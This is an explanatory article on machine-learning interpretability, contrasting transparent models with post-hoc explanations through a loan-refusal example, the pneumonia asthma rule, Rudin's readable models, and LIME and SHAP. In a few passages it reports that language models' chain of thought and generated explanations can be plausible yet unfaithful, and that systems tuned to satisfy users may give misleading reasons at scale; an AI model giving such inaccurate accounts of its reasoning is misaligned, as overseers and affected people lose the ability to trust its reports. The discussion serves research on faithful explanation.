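# Transparency and post-hoc justification as grounds for trusting machine decisions

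## What is the difference between seeing how a machine decides and being given reasons afterwards?

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use computer models to score people, who often want to know why they got their result. A model is transparent if a person can inspect it and understand how it gets from the data to the result. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the decision produced separately from the mechanism that made it, usually afterwards. People offer both as grounds for trusting machine decisions, and loosely call both "interpretability" or "explainable AI".

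Suppose a bank has just refused a woman a loan. Some years ago, the bank gave a learning algorithm a large set of records of past loans, each showing what the bank knew about the borrower and whether that borrower repaid. The algorithm used these records to fit a model, which is a calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. The model takes in facts about a person and produces a score, in this case an estimated chance of repayment. The bank then applies a separate decision rule to the score, lending if it is above a cutoff and refusing if it is below.

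She asks why, and the bank could hand her any of four things:

- the full scoring formula, with every parameter and the cutoff
- a description of how the bank trained the model
- a list of the factors that counted most against her
- a written paragraph of reasons, of the sort a loan officer might compose

The formula and the training description concern the mechanism, while the list and the paragraph are usually post-hoc explanations. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) separates the two groups by what they cover. Transparency is about how the model works, and post-hoc explanation is about what else we can learn from it. In a later magazine version of the paper, he also uses the example of a refused loan and gives two reasons why an applicant might want an answer. She may want to strengthen her next application, or she may suspect that the bank relied on a false premise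 and want to contest it.

### Three levels of transparency

The most demanding level is simulatability, which concerns the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation to the output by hand in reasonable time. "Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton points out that human capacity is so limited that the threshold can vary by only a few orders of magnitude.

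A model is decomposable if a person can say what each input, parameter and calculation means. In a credit model, for example, one parameter might be the number of points that each late payment takes off the score.

Algorithmic transparency means that people understand a model's training procedure well enough to say what it will converge to. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Mathematicians can prove that, under ordinary conditions, training such a model will converge to one best set of weights, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple units.

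A model can have one kind of transparency without the others. Suppose the bank uses a linear model with 5,000 inputs, most of which its analysts engineered from the raw records, such as ratios of ratios and logarithms of moving averages. The mathematics of training is the same as with five inputs, so the model has algorithmic transparency. But it has neither of the other two kinds, because the applicant would have to do 5,000 multiplications to work through the decision, and she could not say what many of the inputs stood for. Such models are fairly common. Lipton observes that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of neural networks, which work on raw or lightly processed data. A bank that picks a linear model because it is "interpretable" may therefore gain algorithmic transparency but lose decomposability.

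A very deep decision tree can be easy to follow for one decision but too large to understand as a whole. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a verdict, and it is decomposable if every question is in plain words. If the tree has 20 levels, the applicant answers 20 questions and can check them all against her own file in a few minutes. But a full tree of that depth has 2<sup>20</sup> end points, just over a million, and nobody can think about all of them at once. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may come in two types, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. The applicant needs only the second type, while a regulator who wants to know whether the tree treats some group of borrowers badly needs the first.

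*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of roughly 400 contributions, adopts the three levels but nests them, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This seems wrong on Lipton's definitions. If the inputs of a three-input linear model are renamed A, B and C, the applicant can still do the sum in her head, but she has no idea what it is about. Similarly, the arithmetic of a neural network with three units fits on a sheet of paper, yet training it again from a different random start may produce different parameters. The nesting holds only if simulatability already includes an understanding of the parts, and it is more useful to keep the two separate, since a person can carry out a calculation correctly without knowing what it means.

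The survey also covers the audience, which the 2016 essay mostly leaves out. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues point out that even a plain regression model, transparent to a statistician, may need post-hoc visualisation before a lay reader can follow it. European judges have reached a similar view. In a case that the Court of Justice of the European Union summarised in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian telephone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment rated the customer's credit too low. The judges held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how, and that merely handing over an algorithm does not achieve this. A detailed step-by-step description does not suffice either, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. The judges thought it may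 help to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. So the first item on the bank's list, which discloses the most, could leave the applicant no better informed.

### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

Lipton sorts post-hoc explanations into text, visualisation, local explanation and explanation by example.

Text explanations often come from a second model. He describes a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model chooses actions in a game and another turns the first model's internal state into sentences about strategy. The researchers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given, so its sentences may be plausible without describing how the first model chose. The bank's paragraph of reasons could come from a system like this. A language model writes its chain of thought, a step-by-step text, before its final answer,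 but that text may also be plausible without describing how the model reached the answer.

Visualisation means drawing what a model has learned. One technique makes a flat map on which inputs that the model represents in similar ways lie close together. Another alters a picture to increase the activation of chosen units inside an image classifier. When researchers tried this on one network, dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably because the training set contained so many animals.

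A local explanation covers only a single case and others close to it. For an image, it may be a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that would change the output most if altered. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel can produce a very different map. Another approach fits a small linear model that imitates the large one near the case being explained. A list of the factors that counted most against an applicant is typically local too, and often comes from feature attribution, a family of methods that give each input a number for its share in the output.

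Explanation by example points to similar cases. The bank might show the applicant the five past borrowers whose records the model treats as most like hers, four of whom defaulted. Doctors do something like this when they cite case studies to support a treatment.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count six kinds of post-hoc explanation, because they list feature relevance separately and add explanation by simplification, in which researchers build a simpler model to stand in for the whole original. Post-hoc explanation is attractive because the bank can keep its most accurate model, however opaque, and explain its decisions afterwards. It is also the only way people explain their own decisions. Human beings have none of the three levels of transparency, as Lipton notes, and the process by which a loan officer decides may differ from the process by which she explains her decision.

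He acknowledges that the division is not absolute, since some post-hoc techniques try to work out how much particular parameters matter, which he counts as an aim of transparency. The list of factors shows this overlap. If the bank uses a short linear model, anyone can calculate the list by multiplying each weight in the formula by the applicant's value, but if it uses a deep network, a separate method with its own assumptions produces a list that looks the same. The applicant cannot tell from the list how it was produced.

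Models advertised as transparent also need checking. Attention mechanisms, which weight some words of a text more than others, were once regarded as built-in explanations of a neural network's decisions, but later tests cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, conclude that developers who call a model "inherently interpretable" have to prove it with the same tests they apply to post-hoc methods.

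### Cause, correctness and the next case

When the applicant asks "why?", she might want to know what caused this output, whether it is right, or whether the system will be right next time. People often treat these as the same question, but answering one can leave the others unanswered.

Suppose the list puts late payments at the top, and late payments did lower the score. The list has correctly identified a cause, but the output is wrong because the late payments belong to another customer with the same name. A decision can also be correct even though nothing about the customer caused it, as when a bank tosses a coin and refuses someone who would have defaulted. Lipton argues that an explanation useful for contesting a decision must contain claims that someone could show to be false, along with some way of changing the decision if they are. The late-payment entry meets the first condition,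 but "Your overall profile did not meet our criteria" does not.

It is harder to establish that a model will be right next time, because it can score well on old data for reasons that will not last. Lipton's best example comes from Caruana and colleagues, who in 2015 described a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk, which matched the hospital records because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively and more of them had survived. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have received less of the treatment that had lowered their risk. Testing the model on more of the same records would not have exposed the problem, but a doctor who could see how the model used asthma in its predictions would have noticed it quickly.

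Credit scores have a milder version of this problem. A borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending exactly as before, and Lipton notes that such tactics may destroy the score's predictive value. If the bank publishes its formula, it answers the question about cause very well, but it also shows borrowers how to make the formula less reliable.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and rationalisation

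Suppose the bank's paragraph reads, "Your income is too low for the amount you requested." The applicant may find this convincing whether or not it describes what happened in the model. Jacovi and Goldberg use the word plausibility for how convincing an explanation is to human readers, and faithfulness for how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. They complain that many researchers conflate the two. Plausibility and faithfulness can differ widely when a text generator is trained on human explanations, because training pushes it towards sentences that people would write and nothing ties those sentences to the calculation behind the score. When the stakes are high, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation that comes with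 it.

When people rate how faithful an explanation is, their ratings measure its plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a hypothetical system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users find the meaningful words more convincing, so they accept more of the right answers and do better at their task, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

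Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful on the model itself, for instance by deleting the inputs the explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes. It would be a mistake to grade the explanation by how well it matches the reasons an expert would give, because if the model refused an applicant for a bad reason, a faithful explanation has to include that reason.

An explanation simpler than the model probably can't be perfectly faithful to it, since simplifying loses information and will make the explanation wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models, tasks and regions of the input. Páez is more permissive in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Philosophers of science usually hold that an explanation must be true, but scientists also gain understanding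 from idealised models that are literally false, and Páez thinks approximate models of opaque systems can provide understanding too. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants a general picture of the system, but it suits the applicant less well, because she is contesting one decision and the approximation may be wrong about it.

An explanation can also be accurate but incomplete, as when income and postcode both lowered a score and the explanation mentions only income. American lending rules in effect require faithfulness but not completeness. Regulation B, as quoted by the trade site Compliance Alliance, requires a lender's stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". But the official interpretation from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, requires only the principal reasons and doesn't set a number of them.

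Now suppose that the model never used income, and that the applicant scored badly because of her postcode. If her income is still too low for the loan by any sensible standard, the bank's sentence is a decent justification, a reason for thinking the decision correct whether or not it produced the decision. She can check it with a payslip and a calculator. But if the bank presents the same sentence as the *cause* of the refusal, it is a rationalisation.

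Lipton notes that people also give misleading reasons for their decisions. Journalists and social scientists have shown that admissions and hiring decisions credited to "leadership" or "originality" often disguise discrimination by race or gender. He worries that developers who tune explanations to satisfy users will, deliberately or not, build systems that give misleading reasons on a large scale. Justifications are useful, but they cannot settle whether race influenced a hiring decision. That influence bears on whether the decision was legal, and an employer cannot defend the decision by pointing to a better reason they could have used.

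### What it means to trust the model

Trust can mean confidence that a model is accurate. Lipton remarks that if it meant only this, a good enough record of predictions would be sufficient for trust and interpretability would serve no purpose. Trust can also mean feeling at ease with a model one understands, even if understanding it has no other use. Or it can mean willingness to give up control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. A bank loses nothing by handing loan decisions to a model that errs only where a human loan officer would err too, but it has a reason to keep an officer if the model errs on applications that any officer would get right.

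Some philosophers think the word "trust" does not apply to machines. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reviews the dispute, in which Thomas Metzinger has dismissed "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense and others object that a machine has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility. None of Lipton's senses of trust requires a machine to have emotions or bear responsibility, so the objection can be set aside here.

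*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude of a person who has something to lose, such as a loan officer who risks a default or an applicant who risks being refused a loan she deserves. Trustworthiness is the model's ability to do some specified thing, which the paper calls a contract. Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. This suggests testing whether trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust the model, making the model worse, and measuring again. If their trust came from an attractive screen design, it will stay the same, and it was unwarranted even if the original model was good.

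Explanations should therefore sometimes reduce trust, because they can reveal errors. Studies that measure only whether trust went up miss this. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a weak correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which doesn't show how much of that trust the systems deserved. People who trust a model more than it deserves over-rely on it and follow its output when it is wrong, while people who trust it too little ignore a tool that would have helped.

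An explanation can also make a poor model useful. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time overall, but more often for some groups than for others. Suppose it is right for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, and the two groups are the same size. Without an explanation, the model is no more accurate than a coin toss. An officer who learns the pattern from an explanation can follow the model for salaried applicants, do the opposite for self-employed ones, and be right 90% of the time.

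In their account, warranted trust can come from two sources. A doctor may earn it by citing respectable studies for her advice, or by a long history of correct diagnoses. The first kind, which they call intrinsic trust, requires that the user understand the model's *true* reasoning and that this reasoning match the user's idea of how such decisions should be made. An unfaithful explanation cannot provide it, and neither can a simple formula if the user has no idea what sound lending looks like. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's track record. It requires that the test cases resemble those the model will be used on, so a bank that tested its model on salaried borrowers has shown little about how well it works for self-employed ones.

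*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) questions the assumption, made in much of the literature, that explanation comes before trust. It argues that people may need trust precisely because explanation is difficult. Páez doubts that even high accuracy and a clear post-hoc explanation together are enough for trust, because trusting a system involves deciding to act on its output, and that decision also depends on a person's goals, resources and appetite for risk. A bank that can absorb some bad loans and an applicant who needs this one may see the same track record and explanation and reasonably disagree about whether to rely on the model.

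## What does a model simple enough to read let us know?

Suppose the bank replaces its model with a scorecard short enough to print on the refusal letter:

score = 40 + 3 × (years in current job) − 5 × (late payments) + 10 (if she owns a home)

The bank lends at 50 points or more. An applicant who has four years in her job and two late payments, and who doesn't own a home, gets 40 + 12 − 10 = 42, so the bank refuses her. The scorecard is simulatable and decomposable, and she can work out a good deal from it without asking the bank.

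| If her file had shown | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| no late payments | 52 | approved |
| one late payment | 47 | refused |
| seven years in the job | 51 | approved |
| one late payment and five years in the job | 50 | approved |
| a home of her own | 52 | approved |

She also knows which factors played no direct part. If someone at the bank says the decision was due to her low income, she can tell that this explanation is false, because the formula doesn't include income.

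She cannot learn from the formula whether 5 points is the right penalty. The arithmetic would work just as well with 2 or 9, so she would need the repayment records behind the penalty to judge it. She also cannot learn from the formula whether her own file is accurate, though she does know that two wrongly recorded late payments would account for 10 points, enough to change the result.

It is also hard to tell from a formula whether an input stands in for a protected trait. People who have spent many years in one job tend to be older, and home ownership may differ between ethnic groups, but the scorecard mentions neither age nor ethnicity. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, for example, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model to identify people who had had a heart attack from the survey answers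 of 442,067 Americans. At a single cutoff, a readable model found 89% of the men's heart attacks but only 75% of the women's. Deleting every term that mentioned sex shrank the gap, which averaged about 13 percentage points over repeated runs, to about 4, and the researchers attribute the rest to other answers that carry information about sex. They measured the gap by running the model on men and women and counting the heart attacks it found. Reading the model did show them where sex interacted with age, general health and smoking, but they didn't need to read it to fix the gap, since separate cutoffs for men and women closed it just as well in a model nobody could read.

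### The pneumonia model and its asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best. On one set of patients, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

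One of the less accurate methods produced if-then rules that people could read, including the asthma rule mentioned earlier. That rule rated asthma patients as safer because aggressive treatment, usually intensive care, had kept more of them alive. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

The researchers chose logistic regression over neural networks for use on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a network, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but they worried that it might contain similar rules that nobody could find. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, leading the network to rate them as safe to send home.

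In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, went back to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used an additive model, which has this form:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g₁(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a graph that converts one fact into points, and each g is a coloured grid that does the same for a pair of facts. The model had 46 graphs and ten grids. A patient's probability of death is 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>), where s is the sum of the patient's points and a baseline of about −2.2. The baseline alone corresponds to a 10% risk. A fever above 41.5°C adds about one point, so a patient with that fever and otherwise average points would have a total of −1.2, or a 23% risk.

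The additive model had the highest AUC, 0.857, of the five methods the researchers tried. It also contained the asthma rule, as a graph that stepped down for patients with asthma. The researchers could remove the rule by setting that graph to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. They noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the score, and suspected the same cause. The 1990s neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a conference talk. Nobody knew at the time because the rule-learning method had not happened to produce a rule about it.

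The asthma rule improved the model's test score because hospitals had given the test patients the same care. People could find the rule by reading the model because an additive model keeps asthma's contribution in one place, where anyone can see whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk. A neural network combines asthma with the other inputs over many steps of calculation.

The graph for asthma looks no more suspicious than the graph for cancer, which shows a rise in risk. Both fit the data. A reader could see that the asthma graph was dangerous only by knowing that asthma makes pneumonia more serious and that hospitals respond to it with intensive care. A statistician without that knowledge might have approved the model. For some purposes, approval would have been correct. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) called it a good model for health insurers but said it needs repair before anyone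 uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer presumably wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, and asthma patients did do better under that care.

The repair also required medical knowledge. The records contained few asthma patients who had gone without aggressive treatment, so doctors had to judge how high the redrawn graph should be. This suggests that inspection, in general, catches only the errors an expert can recognise. Doctors will accept a rule that is wrong in a way medicine has not yet noticed.

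### Coefficients that change sign

"Minus 5 per late payment" is a fact about late payments given the other inputs in the formula, not about late payments alone, and it can change when those inputs do. Lipton gives the example of flu vaccination, which can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes inputs such as old age.

| | Vaccinated people who caught flu | Unvaccinated people who caught flu |
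|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Young | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Everyone | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

A model whose only input is vaccination gives it a positive weight, because vaccinated people caught flu more often. If the analyst adds age, the weight becomes negative, because vaccination halves the risk in both age groups. Both calculations are correct. Old people in this example are more likely to catch flu and also more likely to get vaccinated, so without an age column the vaccination weight includes the effect of age as well.

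The same could happen to the scorecard. If the bank added income to it, the penalty for a late payment might drop from 5 points to 2, and the applicant would then get different reasons for a decision about the same behaviour. Caruana and colleagues give this warning about their own graphs. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps slightly at age 67, which might reflect retirement and a change of insurance, the effect of some other variable, or an accident of the data. They could see the jump but could not tell which explanation was right.

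### Many models, about equally accurate

Suppose the bank has a second scorecard, which starts at 45 points, adds 2 per year in the job, takes off 1 per late payment and adds 8 for a home. On the bank's past loans it is exactly as accurate as the first. It gives our applicant 45 + 8 − 2 = 51, so she would get the loan.

The Rashomon set is statisticians' name for the models that come close to the best achievable accuracy on some data. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. These sets may often be large. In the heart-attack study, all ten models had AUCs between 0.8395 and 0.8440 with the main set of inputs. The tree-based models' scores correlated at about 0.99 with the readable model's scores. The correlation was only 0.83 for two "tabular foundation models", which developers train in advance on huge numbers of other tables, usually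 artificial ones. So models can be almost equally accurate overall and still disagree about a fair number of individuals.

This limits what the applicant learns from reading her scorecard. The scorecard shows exactly why this rule led the bank to refuse her, but not that the bank could have used a rule that fit the data equally well and would have approved her. To find that out, she would have to ask which other models the analysts considered and why they rejected them.

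### Rudin's case for readable models

The same abundance of models can be an argument for transparency. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reasons that if many varied models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. She offers this as a likely explanation of what she has seen in practice, and doesn't claim that it must hold for every dataset. She concludes that when a decision seriously affects someone's life, organisations should look for the readable model instead of deploying a black box (a model too complicated or too secret to inspect) and attaching explanations to it. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten, who has no way of knowing it.

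Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin sets it beside a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
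3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a further rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. On the Broward County data the list had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS.

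A defendant's lawyer can use this list as the loan applicant used her scorecard. The list predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences but not for a 24-year-old with the same record. It also predicts one for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record, and the lawyer might well object to that in court. The judge can see that the list ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. She also worries about typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Reading the list does not settle whether it is fair. Rudin reports that age and criminal history correlate with race in all her datasets, so a list that omits race may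 still flag one group more often.

The comparison is weaker evidence about accuracy than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS, rather than a machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin thinks from its documentation that people could understand it if the company published it. The example therefore shows that the courts gained no accuracy from the secrecy, which is a good reason to object to it, but it is little evidence about whether complexity ever improves accuracy.

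In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin was on a team that instead submitted a readable additive model, which won a prize. She reports that readable models and black boxes performed equally well on the contest data. She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Her team gained more from being able to read the results, which helped them find errors in the data that they could then correct.

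She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well readable models do on the same task.

### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

Rudin makes her strongest claim about tables with meaningful columns, such as loan files and medical records. For images and raw text, the most accurate systems are usually large neural networks, and people who want to understand them have to look for ways to make the networks themselves readable.

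For tabular data, the older evidence supports her. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were only slightly more accurate.

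Larger benchmarks are less favourable to simple models. *TabArena* (2025) tests many methods on 51 tables and reports each one's improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than that method's, averaged over the tables. Improvability was about 31% for tuned linear models and between 6% and 9% for the leading neural networks and boosted trees (which add together the outputs of many small decision trees). So where a linear model has an error of 10, the best method would typically have about 7.

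Tabular foundation models have since pulled further ahead. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), its developers' own report, gives results on two leaderboards for improvability, where lower is better. Tuned CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, scores 11% and 19%, against 2% and 9% for the new model. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds that other foundation models perform best on a separate collection of 44 tables where the task is to predict a number. These models work very differently from the scorecard. They take the bank's past loans as part of the input and make a prediction for the new applicant directly, without fitting any parameters to the bank's data, so no number inside them corresponds to "points per late payment".

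Yet in the heart-attack study the loss was close to zero. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.8405, the readable additive model 0.8430 and the best foundation model 0.8440. If error means 1 minus AUC, the improvability of logistic regression here is about 2%, compared with TabArena's average of 31%. The readable model also scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the foundation model took 19 minutes. An average over 51 tables is therefore a poor guide to what a particular bank or hospital would lose by using a readable model.

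The loss also depends on which readable model one picks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. For predicting a number, additive models and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, clearly beat linear models. For choosing between two categories, as in lending, the results mostly overlapped. Some of the 31% therefore probably comes from using a linear model, and a bank could recover part of it with another readable model.

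The more accurate readable models tend to be harder to read. Billa and colleagues class additive models as decomposable, not simulatable. A doctor can study 56 graphs and grids in an afternoon, but Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms. They showed only the six terms that mattered most for each of three patients.

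Short formulas can also be hard to read. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) collected 334 responses to a quiz that asked people to work out what formulas would produce and how they would behave. They used the answers to estimate a readability score out of 100, based on how often people were right and how confident they were. Each extra addition or multiplication lowered the score by about 0.7 points. Each sine, square root or similar operation lowered it by about 4, and applying one such operation directly to the result of another lowered it by a further 4.5. The estimate is rough and explains only about half of the variation, but it suggests that counting terms is a bad way to decide whether a model is readable. Researchers still have to test by experiment whether being able to read a model helps people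 make better decisions with it.

*General Pitfalls* recommends starting with a linear model, moving to an additive one and then to something more complex, and measuring the gain at each step. This is sensible, but the measurement can mislead. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues gave their models a previous heart diagnosis and a chest scan, which doctors usually have only after they suspect heart disease, every model's AUC rose by about 0.05. That gain is more than ten times the largest difference between any two models on the main set of inputs, and it would be useless for screening people whose hearts no doctor has examined yet. Similarly, models scored better on the pneumonia test if they rated asthma patients as safe. If a hospital corrects that rule, its model may well score worse on the old records but be safer for new patients.

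## Do methods that rank the important inputs describe the model correctly?

American lenders must give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision. A list of the factors that counted most against her seems a natural way to do this, but the common methods for extracting such a list from an opaque model calculate different things.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works on any model that will return an output for a given input. For a text classifier it goes like this:

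1. Treat the text as a set of words, each of which can be present or absent.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using at most K words. The weights of this small model are the explanation.

For pictures, the parts are patches of similar pixels, which LIME greys out instead of deleting. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

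Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, z is an altered copy, π(z) is the closeness weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The sum measures how badly g imitates f near the case in question.

Ribeiro and colleagues mention two ways LIME can fail. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no short linear model will imitate it well. And if a classifier recognises "retro" photographs by their sepia tone, greying out patches won't reveal that. To test faithfulness, they trained readable classifiers that used at most ten words per product review, so they knew which words mattered, and LIME found over 90% of them. This is encouraging, but models simple enough to check this way are also the easiest to imitate. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also warns that the explanation itself is uncertain, because the randomly altered copies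 of the input add some noise.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply them to a model, put the inputs in some order, add them one at a time, and credit each with the change in output when it arrives. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

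Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that excludes i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are available. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

A model usually can't run with half its inputs missing, so somebody has to decide what v(S) means. SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, uses the model's average output over people who share the available inputs. They proved that among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have all three of these properties:

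- The contributions and the average output add up to the actual output.
- An absent input gets zero.
- If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its value does not fall.

For a linear model with independent inputs, the formula simplifies to the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Our applicant scored 42 on the scorecard from the last section. If the average borrower has six years in the job and one late payment, and half of borrowers own a home, the average score is 58.

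| Factor | Calculation | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 3 × (4 − 6) | −6 |
| Late payments | −5 × (2 − 1) | −5 |
| Home | 10 × (0 − 0.5) | −5 |

The values add up to −16, the difference between her score of 42 and the average of 58. But years in the job ranks first only because the average borrower has six. If the average were four, that entry would be zero, even though another year would still give her 3 points. The table correctly explains why she scored below average, but it is easy to misread as advice on how to raise her score.

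Correlated inputs cause a further problem, because two versions of SHAP treat them differently. Suppose a model takes in income and postcode but ignores postcode, and that all the bank's customers in any given postcode have the same income. One version averages over people who share the applicant's postcode. Since her postcode determines her income, it gets half the credit for an output it never affected. The other version assumes that inputs are independent, as programmers often do to simplify the calculation. It correctly gives postcode no credit, but it has to run the model on people who don't exist, such as high earners in a postcode where everyone has a low income.

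### Two banks with the same list

Suppose a loan applicant has a recent late payment and started her job recently. Bank A refuses a loan only if both factors are present, while Bank B refuses if either is. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, and the baseline is a person with neither factor.

| Order of adding the factors | Bank A: late payment | Bank A: short job | Bank B: late payment | Bank B: short job |
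|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment, then short job | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Short job, then late payment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Both banks refuse her and give her the same list, which attributes half of the refusal to each factor. If she clears the late payment, Bank A will approve her, but Bank B will refuse her again. She cannot tell from the list which outcome to expect, so she cannot use it to decide what to do.

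A cleverer calculation wouldn't help. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) lists the axioms behind Shapley values, and two of them are enough to force this result. The values must add up to the change in output, which is 1, and factors that play the same part must get equal shares. What would help is an extra number for the pair:

v(both) − v(late payment only) − v(short job only) + v(neither)

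This is +1 for Bank A, where the factors do harm only together, and −1 for Bank B, where either factor makes the other redundant. But a model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs, as well as groups of three or more, so a list that includes them all would be long.

The example also shows that whether a list of important inputs counts as faithful depends on the test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, describes several tests that are not equivalent. Researchers may delete the top-ranked inputs and see whether the output changes, or keep only those inputs and see whether it stays the same. Deleting the late payment changes Bank A's decision but not Bank B's, while keeping only the late payment preserves Bank B's refusal but not Bank A's. The same list therefore passes the first test only at Bank A and the second only at Bank B. Another test checks whether the numbers assigned to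 the inputs add up to the output, but SHAP passes that automatically.

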